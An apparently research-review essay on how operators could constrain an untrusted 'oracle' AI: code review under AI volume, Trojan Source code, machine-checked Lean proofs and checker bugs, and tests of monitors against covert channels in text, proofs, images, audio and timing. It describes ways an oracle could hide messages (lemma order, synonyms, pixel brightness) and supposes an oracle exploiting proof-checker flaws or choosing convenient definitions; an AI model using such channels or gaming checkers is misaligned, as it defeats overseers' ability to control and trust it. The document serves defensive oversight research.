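Code review is supposed to catch what the programmer missed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. It analyzes 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the company's code. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. By the end, AI had written about 90% of them.

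The share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but weak evidence about security, because people undo changes that cause visible trouble, and an insecure program can run for years without causing any. In their paper, He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects and incidents.

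Meanwhile, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a human colleague reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. On these figures, the number of pull requests that no human colleague reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

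The AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as comparable ones by the same developer in the same month, and they drew slightly more comments. The problem was the total volume of changes, and an oracle that answers in code faster than its operators can read would have the same problem.

Open-source AI projects show a smaller difference. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 code repositories and found that people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. The review rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared after adjustment for who contributed each change, so a few prolific contributors may explain it.

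### Code that looks different to a compiler

Even a reviewer who reads every line of code may not see what the computer will do. *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2021) disclosed a way to write source code so that a person reads it differently from the compiler, the program that turns it into something a computer can run.

The trick uses invisible characters that control the order in which text appears on screen. Writers need them to mix Arabic or Hebrew, which run from right to left, with English. In source code, they can rearrange what the reviewer sees, while the compiler follows the original order. The reviewer may then mistake a real instruction for a comment, which the compiler ignores, or the reverse. The attack worked in all 12 programming languages tested, and the characters usually survive copying and pasting.

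Boucher and Anderson reported the problem to 19 software suppliers and gave them 99 days before publication. Nine committed to a fix. The code hosts GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket and the editor Visual Studio Code now make the characters visible, and the editor Emacs highlights suspicious uses. The Rust compiler rejects the characters, and the GCC compiler warns about them. The LLVM compiler project put its check in a separate tool to avoid slowing compilation, and the Java team considered the matter a problem for code editors.

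Before publication, GitHub searched more than a billion changes for signs of the technique and found 7,444 matches. Of these, 98.8% were false alarms. The rest used similar tricks, for example to obscure JavaScript, which isn't necessarily malicious.

Unlike the flaws in the benchmarks, this kind of code is very unlikely to arise by accident. It is a hidden payload meant for the compiler. An operator can ban these characters, just as it can ban the ones hidden in Copilot's links, and code that has to display Arabic can refer to them by number instead. A related trick uses lookalike letters from different alphabets, which an operator can prevent by restricting code to the basic Latin alphabet. Neither measure helps against an insecure line that is fully visible.

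### The same fix in words

Suppose the technician's backup program can't connect because it can't verify the server's security certificate. The oracle could supply a script that accepts any certificate. The technician pastes it in, the backup runs, and an attacker on the network can now impersonate the server.

The oracle could instead write, "Set the backup program to accept any certificate." The technician then has to understand the sentence, find the setting and change it. The instruction may sound wrong to them, and the program's manual may warn against it. If the advice names a package, the technician may look it up before installing it. Retyping code also removes any invisible characters.

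None of the experiments above gave people the same fix in both forms, so the evidence for this advantage is indirect. Jost and colleagues cite a laboratory study of 54 Android developers in which those who used Stack Overflow, a forum full of code to copy, wrote less secure programs than those who used official documentation or books. The forum's advice may simply have been worse. In another study they cite, on storing passwords, copying and pasting improved security, so copying helps when the code is good.

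Describing a fix in words also doesn't supply steps that the oracle leaves out. In the connection task set by Mousavi and colleagues, no participant's program checked the server's name, with or without Copilot. Readers who write their own code can also add mistakes. Two people working without Copilot on the Gmail task failed to encrypt the connection, a mistake that nobody using Copilot made.

Other programs can test code, scan it and sometimes prove things about it before anyone relies on it, which is a clear advantage over a description. A description is also slow to carry out, and a technician in a hurry may paste it into a second AI system and ask for the script, which removes most of the benefit of giving a description. A description is probably the safer answer for a change to one setting, but it isn't a realistic alternative to a program of a thousand lines. The operator then has to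 rely on tests, vetted packages and running the program on an isolated machine.

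## Proofs and programs that a computer can check

Testing can reveal flaws in an oracle's program but can't show that none are left. A stricter rule is to accept an answer only with a machine-checked proof. The proof is written in a formal language, which gives every statement one exact meaning, and a small trusted program called a proof checker verifies it.

The blog post *Prediction* (2025) makes the optimistic case that, in software, it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

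### From computer algebra to formal answers

*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* starts from the narrower problem that computer algebra systems, which solve equations and work out integrals, can mishandle special cases. One such system gives the integral of xⁿ as xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), which is undefined when n is −1. The right answer in that case is ln x. A larger AI system that relied on such software could pass the error on or exploit it.

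The paper's remedy is to connect computer algebra systems to theorem provers, programs that accept only results derived from axioms. A prover built on top of an algebra system inherits that system's mistakes. Rebuilding the algebra inside a prover avoids them, but existing algebra systems took hundreds of person-years to build. The paper deals only with mathematics and doesn't propose that oracles answer only in a formal language.

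One participant in an online discussion of oracle designs suggested having an oracle solve mathematical problems while a second system only checked the proofs. The participant assumed that a correct formal proof contains no hidden message. Another replied that it is easy to hide a message in a correct proof by adding unnecessary steps and lemmas (intermediate results). People would struggle to tell which ones the proof needed.

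### Many proofs of the same theorem

The reply is right, because a checker shows that a proof is valid, not that it is the only valid one. If an oracle can choose among k acceptable proofs, its choice can carry up to log₂ k bits, as with any other list of answers. Ten lemmas that don't depend on one another can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, so their order alone could carry almost 22 bits, even if the proof needed all ten.

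The operators can close this channel if they only need to know whether something is true. They write the statement themselves, run the checker on an isolated machine, delete the proof and release the verdict at a fixed time. Each question then reveals at most one bit, which is whether the oracle supplied a valid proof.

This is better than an ordinary yes-or-no oracle in one respect, because a sound checker makes a false "yes" impossible. But the oracle can still send a signal by withholding a proof, and the operators can't tell that from a real failure to find one.

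Deleting the proof also removes the explanation, which is often what mathematicians want most. Deletion doesn't work when the answer is a program, because the operators need the program itself.

### What the checker guarantees

Mathematicians and programmers use the formal language Lean to write proofs that a computer can check. Lean's checker is called the kernel. If the kernel works correctly, an accepted proof shows that the stated theorem follows from Lean's axioms, but not that the statement means what the reader thinks it means.

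Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A natural-looking version in Lean is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Somebody would notice this mistake, because no valid proof of that version can exist. A misstatement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because the checker will accept a proof of it.

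Formal code can also prove less than its readers assume. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those results didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

Some statements are too long to check at a glance. For example, the company Axiom proved a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. That statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions, and thought the best evidence that they were right was the existence of the proof. This is reasonable evidence if the system is honest,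 but much weaker if the same untrusted oracle writes both the definitions and the proof, because the oracle could choose definitions that make the proof easy.

The guarantee doesn't extend to prose either. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up, and finds that they don't correspond. The theorem is still proved, but someone who learns the argument from the written version is relying on reasoning that no computer has checked. An oracle's explanation of its own proof would also be unchecked, and readers might trust it too much because the proof beside it had passed.

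### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, and it is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof written with Anthropic's AI model Claude. A day later, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

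The certification covers both the statement and the proof. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year earlier. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. For an oracle, this is close to ideal because people set the question before the AI wrote the answer.

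Even so, the source files were not safe to open carelessly. Lean code is a kind of active content, because compiling it can run other code. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put it in a sandbox because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. The Lean community ran its final checks of the Riemann proof on an inert export, a file that lists the proof steps and can't execute anything.

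Almost all of the proof remained unread. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 contain supporting material. Every file except the main one is imported by at least one other, but an imported file can still contain unused lines. Reading everything at 1,000 lines a day would take more than 46 years.

A much shorter version, of 76,000 lines for example, would take 76 days at the same pace. Shortening a proof this much would also remove most of the places to hide a message. Suppose, for illustration, that the author has one free choice between two options in each line. The long version could then contain about two megabytes of hidden data, and the short one about 9,500 bytes. The short version would be too small to hide a large file, but it could still hold almost 600 encryption keys of 128 bits.

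If the oracle shortens its own proof, it decides which choices remain. A trusted program would give better protection if it deleted unused steps, renamed everything and put the lemmas in a fixed order, which is a form of canonicalisation. Some capacity would remain, because the program couldn't reduce every proof of a theorem to the same one.

A short proof can still be hard to understand. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported on 25 November that the result still lacked a complete human explanation.

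### Flaws in the checkers

A proof checker reads untrusted input, so it can have flaws just as an image parser can. An attack would usually make a false theorem look proved.

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report that isolated the flaw.

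A second checker, nanoda, had also accepted the false proof because of an unrelated flaw. Its developer had fixed that flaw a week before the report, but the copy in use was out of date. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on the blog Machine Logic, took this as evidence against relying on independent checkers. Its author knew of no case of one catching an error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura described several more kernel flaws that an OpenAI cybersecurity model had helped to find, and nanoda caught all of them. A second checker therefore seems worth having if its operators keep it up to date.

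Flaws outside the kernel can also mislead people. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes an error in Lean's text handling that made an absurdly short proof look as if it had been checked. The flaw affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version listed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). It was therefore important that separately written checkers also accepted the Riemann Hypothesis proof.

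Lean's developers have since added checkers with proofs of their own reliability. One, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Another, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into a different programming language, which guards against flaws in the software used to build con-leche. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under close human supervision.

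Claude therefore wrote one of the programs that certified a proof found with Claude. That arrangement alone shouldn't satisfy someone who fears a misaligned oracle. But the official kernel had checked con-leche's own proof, and other people had contributed further checkers of the Riemann proof, so the certification didn't depend on Claude's honesty.

Some trust is unavoidable. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) builds on the known result that Lean's logic is consistent only if standard set theory remains consistent after infinitely many very large infinite sets are added. Few mathematicians worry about this. Ordinary programming errors are a more likely problem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike in the number found once AI models became good at looking for them. Breitner, who supervised con-leche, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a flaw without being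 asked to. But an oracle rewarded for every accepted proof would gain from exploiting one whenever that was easier than finding an honest proof.

### Proofs about programs

Formal proofs can also address the insecure code that models often write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

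The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved the tested code exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a built-in check of something the programmer assumed). The results cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library.

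*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes about 180 million lines of proofs. People don't have to read those lines, but they do have to trust the description of the machine. The proofs cover single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor few laptops or phones use, and assume a simplified model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

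This is still directly useful to an oracle's operator because, under the stated conditions, it rules out the memory errors behind many attacks through image and audio files. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a memory flaw in libexpat, which parses XML, the format SVG is based on.

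A more ambitious project proved that the code of the messaging app Signal has security properties such as authentication, which prevents impersonation. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of proof that rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor rules. An expert could review the 26,000 lines, but a mistake in them could undermine the whole proof.

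Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells verification, but other evidence supports them. *log who watches the watchers* describes a compression program that ten AI agents built and proved correct in Lean. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the application code but did find two bugs, both in parts that the proofs didn't cover.

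### Which questions have provable answers

A question suits this method if people can state it exactly and the answer follows from assumptions they accept. Questions in mathematics and software often meet both conditions, but most questions people seek advice on don't.

| Question | What a proof could establish | What people must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is this theorem true? | It follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement says what they meant |
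| Can this parser write outside its memory? | It can't on the modelled machine | Whether the real machine matches the model |
| Do these firewall rules keep outsiders away from the database? | The rules block every such request | Whether there is another way in |
| What dose should this patient take? | The dose stays below a limit if the body clears the drug at a given rate | The rate, the limit and the patient's other illnesses |
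| Should the city raise this tax? | The revenue estimate follows from the assumptions | The assumptions, and whose interests matter most |
| Will a rival company cut its prices? | Cutting prices is the rival's best move in a specified game | Whether the rival sees the situation that way |

In the last three rows, the proof covers only the easy part. Axioms alone can't establish that a drug will help a particular patient, because that depends on biology and on evidence from trials. Political advice also involves disagreements about values, which a formal definition of "fair" would hide. If the oracle supplies the assumptions, it can steer the conclusion by choosing them, much as a persuader can mislead by choosing which true facts to mention.

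An operator could still ask for the formal part of such an answer separately. A doctor, for example, would get a checked calculation and a list of assumptions to compare with the patient's records, which is safer than a paragraph that mixes the two. But the doctor would also need to know which assumptions the list left out, and a proof checker can't identify them.

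## Tests of narrower outputs: what they remove and what they cost

Most questions people ask an oracle don't have provable answers, so an operator who distrusts it has to restrict ordinary text, pictures and sound. Researchers have tested such restrictions by hiding information in an output, applying a defence and measuring how much of the information remains. Others have measured how much accuracy a model loses when it has to answer briefly or in a fixed format.

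### Fifteen hidden channels

Metere (2026) ran the broadest of these tests in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*. In the test scenario, an outsider has taken control of an AI agent and wants to smuggle data out in messages that look ordinary, and a monitor cleans every message before it leaves. Metere built fifteen programs that hide random bits in text, images, audio or the timing of messages, and matching programs that try to recover the bits after the cleaning.

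The test measures success as mutual information. Let X be the bit the sender hides and Y the bit the receiver reads. Their mutual information is the sum, over the four combinations of x and y, of

p(x,y) × log₂( p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ).

Here p(x,y) is how often a combination occurs, and p(x) × p(y) is how often it would occur if the receiver were only guessing. With random bits, a receiver who is always right gets 1 bit of information per hidden bit, one who is right 75% of the time gets only about 0.19 bits, and one who guesses gets 0. Metere measures residual capacity this way.

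| Where the sender hid the bits | Defence | Residual capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, lookalike letters, order of data fields | Clean-up that leaves the visible text alone | 0 |
| Spacing, punctuation, choice of synonyms, blocks of encoded data | Rewriting the text or holding it back | 0 |
| Timing of messages | Sending at a fixed pace | 0 |
| Tiny changes to pixel colours | Rounding the colours | 0 |
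| Order of a batch of images | Sorting by a fixed rule | 0 |
| Average brightness of an image | Rounding to one of 8 levels | Up to 3 bits per image |
| Ultrasound and very faint tones | Filtering | 0 |

The monitor's default setting for text makes only the changes in the first row, which Metere calls lossless. These changes, a form of canonicalisation, completely closed the channels in that row. The default setting also flagged every message that used the channels in the second row, but it let all their hidden bits through. Only the full setting, which alters the visible text or blocks the message, closed those channels.

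On average, the default setting removed 60.2% of the capacity of the text channels and the full setting removed 100%. The first figure mostly reflects which channels went into the average. Each channel listed for the default setting was either fully closed or fully open, so adding another invisible-character channel would have raised the average without improving the monitor. (The average covers eleven channels and the published table lists ten, so readers can't recompute it.)

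"Lossless" also fits only some languages. Persian spelling uses one of the invisible characters that the monitor deletes, and replacing Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones could damage Russian text.

In a separate test of wording, with 40 trials per channel, the sender hid bits in synonyms, contractions and the choice between active and passive sentences. The monitor replaced each set of interchangeable wordings with one standard version, and the receiver's accuracy fell from nearly perfect to 51.6%. This works only for choices that the rewriting program knows about, so an oracle could still hide bits in which example it gives or which fact it mentions first. Metere's monitor can instead have a language model rephrase the whole message, which should remove more, but Metere left that option out of the measurements because its results vary from run to run.

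For images, the monitor rounds each colour value to one of 64 levels, which changes it by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. After this rounding, the receiver could only guess at the hidden message, even when the sender knew about the defence. Rounding to 128 levels worked only when the sender didn't know about it. Larger colour changes by the sender would survive rounding to 64 levels, and rounding coarsely enough to remove them starts to visibly alter the image.

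The test covered only simple ways of changing pixels, so a picture could still contain hidden information despite a result of zero. Metere did not test any method as robust as Google's SynthID watermark.

The monitor can limit how much information an image's brightness carries, but it can't remove this channel without making a dark chart and a bright chart the same grey. If it permits eight brightness levels, each image can still carry log₂ 8, or 3 bits, so sending a 128-bit encryption key would take 43 images. If it permits two levels, each image can carry 1 bit.

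Filtering audio removed ultrasound and very faint tones, and the receiver's accuracy fell to between 51% and 53%. Data encoded as audible sound is harder to remove, because a filter that removed it would also ruin speech and music. Metere argues that no classifier can reliably tell such data from ordinary audio. The monitor therefore filters all audio except what an approved program has digitally signed, and an operator can choose to discard unsigned audio altogether. This would suit an oracle whose words go to a fixed speech synthesiser, since the synthesiser can sign its own recordings. The signature would prove where the sound came from but would not restrict the words the oracle chose.

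These results need independent replication. Metere works at Enclawed, whose product includes the monitor, and designed both the hidden channels and the defences. The main text test ran 20 trials for each channel and setting, which is enough to show a large drop in leakage but not to rule out a very small leak. Fourteen of the fifteen channels ended at zero, but an attacker could invent a channel that wasn't tested. Metere points out that an agent can always convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

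### Having another model rewrite the text

Roger and Greenblatt (2023) had already tested full rephrasing in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. They hid random bits in answers to 256 general requests and 254 maths questions, mostly using GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, then had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each answer and tried to recover the bits. Almost every method got fewer than 2 bits per answer through, or about 3 bits per 1,000 characters. Only the methods that damaged the answers most got more than 1 bit per answer through. At 2 bits per answer, a 128-bit key would take 64 answers.

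Paraphrasing removed nearly all the hidden information, with modest drawbacks. It reduced the quality of answers to the general requests by 8%, as judged by GPT-4, but barely affected the maths answers. It also added about 5% to the cost of running GPT-4 at 2023 prices.

The main difficulty is that the operator has to trust the paraphraser, which usually means choosing a weaker model than the oracle. A weaker model may fail to identify what it can safely change. If an answer contains a large prime number for use in encryption, the paraphraser may flag the number as a possible hidden message but be unable to generate another. In a program, it may be unable to determine whether two steps can be reordered. Roger and Greenblatt didn't test code, but they expected it to be harder to paraphrase, so this defence is probably weakest for the answers that can do the most damage when run.

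A paraphraser's training also matters. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use code words in its written reasoning about a series of coin flips. They measured how much more this reasoning helped the model than it helped a second model that hadn't learned the code. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the right answer left a large gap between the two models, while one trained to close the gap nearly eliminated it.

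The successful paraphraser worked by making the hidden information readable to the second model, and the first model could still use it. This is arguably better than deleting the information, because an overseer learns what the message was. However, the training required a model that could read the code, and an operator who suspects an oracle of writing to an unknown accomplice wouldn't have that accomplice to train against. Anwar and colleagues also cite hiding methods designed to survive paraphrasing, so the low figures from 2023 may not hold against a sender that is better at hiding messages.

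### Re-encoding pictures and sound

Re-saving an image in a compressed format is like lightly paraphrasing a text. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stego Battlefield*, tested twelve ways of hiding pictures or text in images, and sent some of the resulting images through social media platforms. Heavy compression by a platform could destroy the hidden content, but a sender could make it survive by simulating the platform's processing while training the hiding method.

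An oracle's operator has an advantage over a social media company because outsiders can't upload test pictures and download the results. The operator can also change the processing without warning. Neither advantage helps if the oracle learns what the processing does, for example from a description in its training data.

Detection was less dependable than compression. The eight detectors that Sun and colleagues tested were nearly perfect on the kinds of images and hiding methods they were trained on, but failed badly on new ones. If such a detector finds nothing, the operator can therefore rule out only familiar methods.

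In *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways*, Frants and Agaian (2025) treat every incoming picture as suspect instead of trying to detect which ones carry hidden messages. They report that resizing and recompression often either fail against modern hiding methods or spoil the picture. Their method adds carefully chosen noise, then removes it with an image-generating model. They tested it against Pulsar, which hides a message in a picture while an AI generates it. Successful recovery of the hidden messages fell to nearly zero, with little visible change to the pictures. Pulsar is a demanding test, but a sender who knew about the defence might adapt, as some did to social media compression.

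Whether an audio watermark survives compression depends heavily on the kind of compression. Brulec and colleagues tested three watermarks and could still detect each in at least 96.7% of recordings after conversion to low-quality MP3, so ordinary compression is almost no defence against such marks. The neural codec TiCodec cut detection to 6.9% for one watermark and to zero for the other two. Another neural codec, DAC, erased one watermark completely but left another detectable at least 96.5% of the time. *NeuMark* reports that WavTokenizer, a codec with extreme compression, greatly reduced how much information a watermark could carry.

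A simple diagram avoids this uncertainty if a trusted program draws it from a list of shapes and labels. A photograph or a piece of music has no such short description, so the operator has to rely on processing that works better against some hiding methods than others.

### Limits on volume

An operator can also limit how much information leaves a system, without trying to find out what is hidden in it. Anthropic adopted a version of this when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. To protect its models' weights, it capped the rate of outbound traffic from the systems that hold them. Unusually heavy traffic can reveal an attempted theft, which security systems can then block. Anthropic described the controls as preliminary and expected to lower the limits until a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected, even after breaking into much of the company's systems.

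The cap protects model weights because they are very large, but it does little to protect short secrets. A cap that made a one-terabyte model take a year to leak would still allow about 254,000 bits a second, enough to leak a 128-bit key in about half a millisecond. Delaying the key by a day would mean limiting output to 16 characters of ordinary text a day. Re-running served text on a trusted copy of the model has the same weakness.

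Metere's monitor limits output more selectively. It gives each destination an allowance of hidden bits, which refills at a fixed rate. A scanner estimates the most bits a suspicious block of text could hide and deducts them from the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. This could hold back a small secret without stopping normal conversation, but the scanner deducts bits only for text it flags as suspicious, so it will deduct them for a harmless serial number and miss a message hidden in natural prose.

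Rounding message send times to a grid left about a fifth of Metere's timing channel open. Sending messages at a fixed pace closed it but made users wait.

### What a fixed format costs

A narrow output is less attractive if it makes the oracle's answers worse. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models to answer maths, science and logic questions in four structured formats, such as JSON and XML, and compared the results with free-text answers. All six open-weight models became less accurate on average, losing 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points when the prompt specified a format and 2.3 to 8.7 when software also blocked any token that would break the format.

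Three newer commercial models lost nothing on average when the prompt only asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost an average of 15.9 points when software enforced the format, almost entirely in formats other than JSON. An operator would need to test the particular model and format together.

Most of the loss in the open-weight models came from asking for a format rather than from enforcing it. The model had to work out the answer and format it correctly at the same time. Letting it answer freely and then convert the answer recovered most of the loss. In a writing test, for example, Qwen3-32B lost 6.8 points of quality when it wrote directly in LaTeX, a typesetting language, but only 0.5 when it converted a finished draft.

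This remedy takes little extra work for an oracle, but the free draft has to stay inside the isolated system, because a draft that someone reads carries the same risks as any other unrestricted answer.

Enforcement can even improve accuracy. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) analyse software that sets the probability of every forbidden answer to zero and scales up the rest. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% and spreads 20% over answers that aren't on the permitted list. Removing those answers raises the right answer's probability to 0.4/0.8, or 50%. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this can't reduce the chance of a right answer if the right answer is permitted and the reasoning before the answer stays the same. In a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, six models gained 2.8 to 5.8 points in accuracy.

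The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the direct test by Lee and colleagues, the model reasoned inside the required format, so enforcing that format could disrupt its reasoning, whereas the proof treats the reasoning as fixed. Both results support letting the oracle reason freely and restricting only its final answer.

This favors the low-bandwidth oracle, which picks its answer from a list that its operators wrote. Choosing from a list need not make the oracle less accurate, but it can't be right if the correct answer isn't on the list.

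### What brevity costs

Short answers can be more accurate than long ones, at least on some problems. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, gave 1,485 benchmark problems to 31 models and found 115 on which small models beat large ones. Hakim then told several models to keep their answers to these problems short, with a limit of 50 words for maths. The large models' accuracy rose by 26.3 points, from 40.2%, apparently because they had been abandoning correct answers as they wrote more.

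This is weaker support for short answers than it looks. Hakim chose problems on which large models had done badly, so almost any change had a good chance of helping. Large models didn't catch up with small ones on reading comprehension, and answers with no reasoning were less accurate than brief ones. Hakim tested older open models, and newer models often reason before writing the visible answer.

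Brevity does more harm when the question itself is misleading. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) at the AI testing company Giskard asked 17 models questions, some based on false stories from sources such as satirical websites. Instructions to answer briefly made 11 of the models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. The researchers suggest that a short answer leaves no room for the explanation needed to reject a falsehood.

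Suppose the technician asks which setting makes the backup program repair damaged files, and no such setting exists. An oracle that must pick from ten named settings can't correct the question, so it will pick a wrong one. The operators can add an eleventh option, "the question rests on a mistake", which seems well worth raising the most information an answer can carry from 3.32 bits to 3.46.

How an answer is shortened matters more than its length. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that training a model to be truthful cut the average number of claims in its biographies from 30.0 to 13.6. The number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the correct share rose from 29% to 63%. The model had learned to leave out claims it had low confidence in. A word limit doesn't specify which claims to cut, so the model may keep a confident error and drop a qualification.

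### Reasons a reader can check

These experiments measure whether the answer is right, but a user also has to decide whether to believe it. A technician who is told just "Restart the backup server" has only the oracle's reputation to judge by. If the answer includes a reason, such as "because its disk filled up on Monday", the technician can check the disk first and has reason to doubt the advice if the disk is half empty.

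A strict enough length limit removes the reasons a reader needs, but allowing more words helps only if the reader can and does check the reasons given. In the debating trials, restricting the AI's output made it less persuasive, but participants also felt they had learned less. A claim that informs careful readers can still mislead someone who reads it in a hurry. An operator might therefore require the oracle to give only one reason, which the user must be able to verify without the oracle.

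Paraphrasing lets an AI give reasons while leaving little room to hide information in them. By Shannon's figures, a reason of 100 characters could hide 60 to 130 bits, perhaps a whole encryption key. At the rate Roger and Greenblatt measured after paraphrasing, it would hide about 0.3 bits on average. A length limit also removes the room for hidden information, but it removes the reason too.

Paraphrasing is therefore the better restriction if the operator mainly fears hidden messages. It does little against persuasion, because a good paraphrase repeats every claim in the original. An operator who fears persuasion has to limit the claims themselves and accept that users will have less information for judging the advice.

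### Charts in words, and readers who can't see or hear

Replacing a chart with a description gives the oracle more control over what the reader notices. A chart of a year's daily disk usage shows the overall trend and the week in March when usage doubled. A two-sentence description includes that week only if the oracle mentions it. A table of 365 numbers would include it, but most people wouldn't find it.

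The operator can avoid this by having the oracle supply the numbers and a trusted program draw the chart. Rounding the numbers limits how much hidden information they can carry. Twelve monthly figures of three digits each carry at most about 120 bits, far fewer than a bitmap of the chart could. The program should also choose the scale, because the oracle could otherwise choose one that exaggerates a small change.

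Restricting an oracle to one modality can exclude some people entirely. Many blind people use screen readers, programs that read text aloud, but these can't read the labels in a diagram converted to a bitmap unless someone supplies them as text. Deaf people can't use speech-only answers. Metere notes that turning data into sound can make it accessible as well as hide information, so a rule that discards unsigned audio might remove the version of a chart that a blind user relies on.

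Plain text is the safest single format for access, because software can turn it into speech or braille. But it is a poor substitute for a complicated diagram, and people who read with difficulty may depend on pictures. It is better to have trusted programs present one restricted answer in several ways. For example, they can turn the same twelve numbers into a chart, a table and a spoken summary. The oracle produces only one answer, so the extra versions give it no more room for a hidden message, but the operator must keep the software for each version secure.

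This advantage disappears if the oracle writes the versions separately. An image's text description for screen readers is a particular risk because it usually doesn't appear on the screen, so a sighted reviewer could approve the picture without seeing the description. The operator should either generate the description from the same data as the picture or make sure that somebody reads it.
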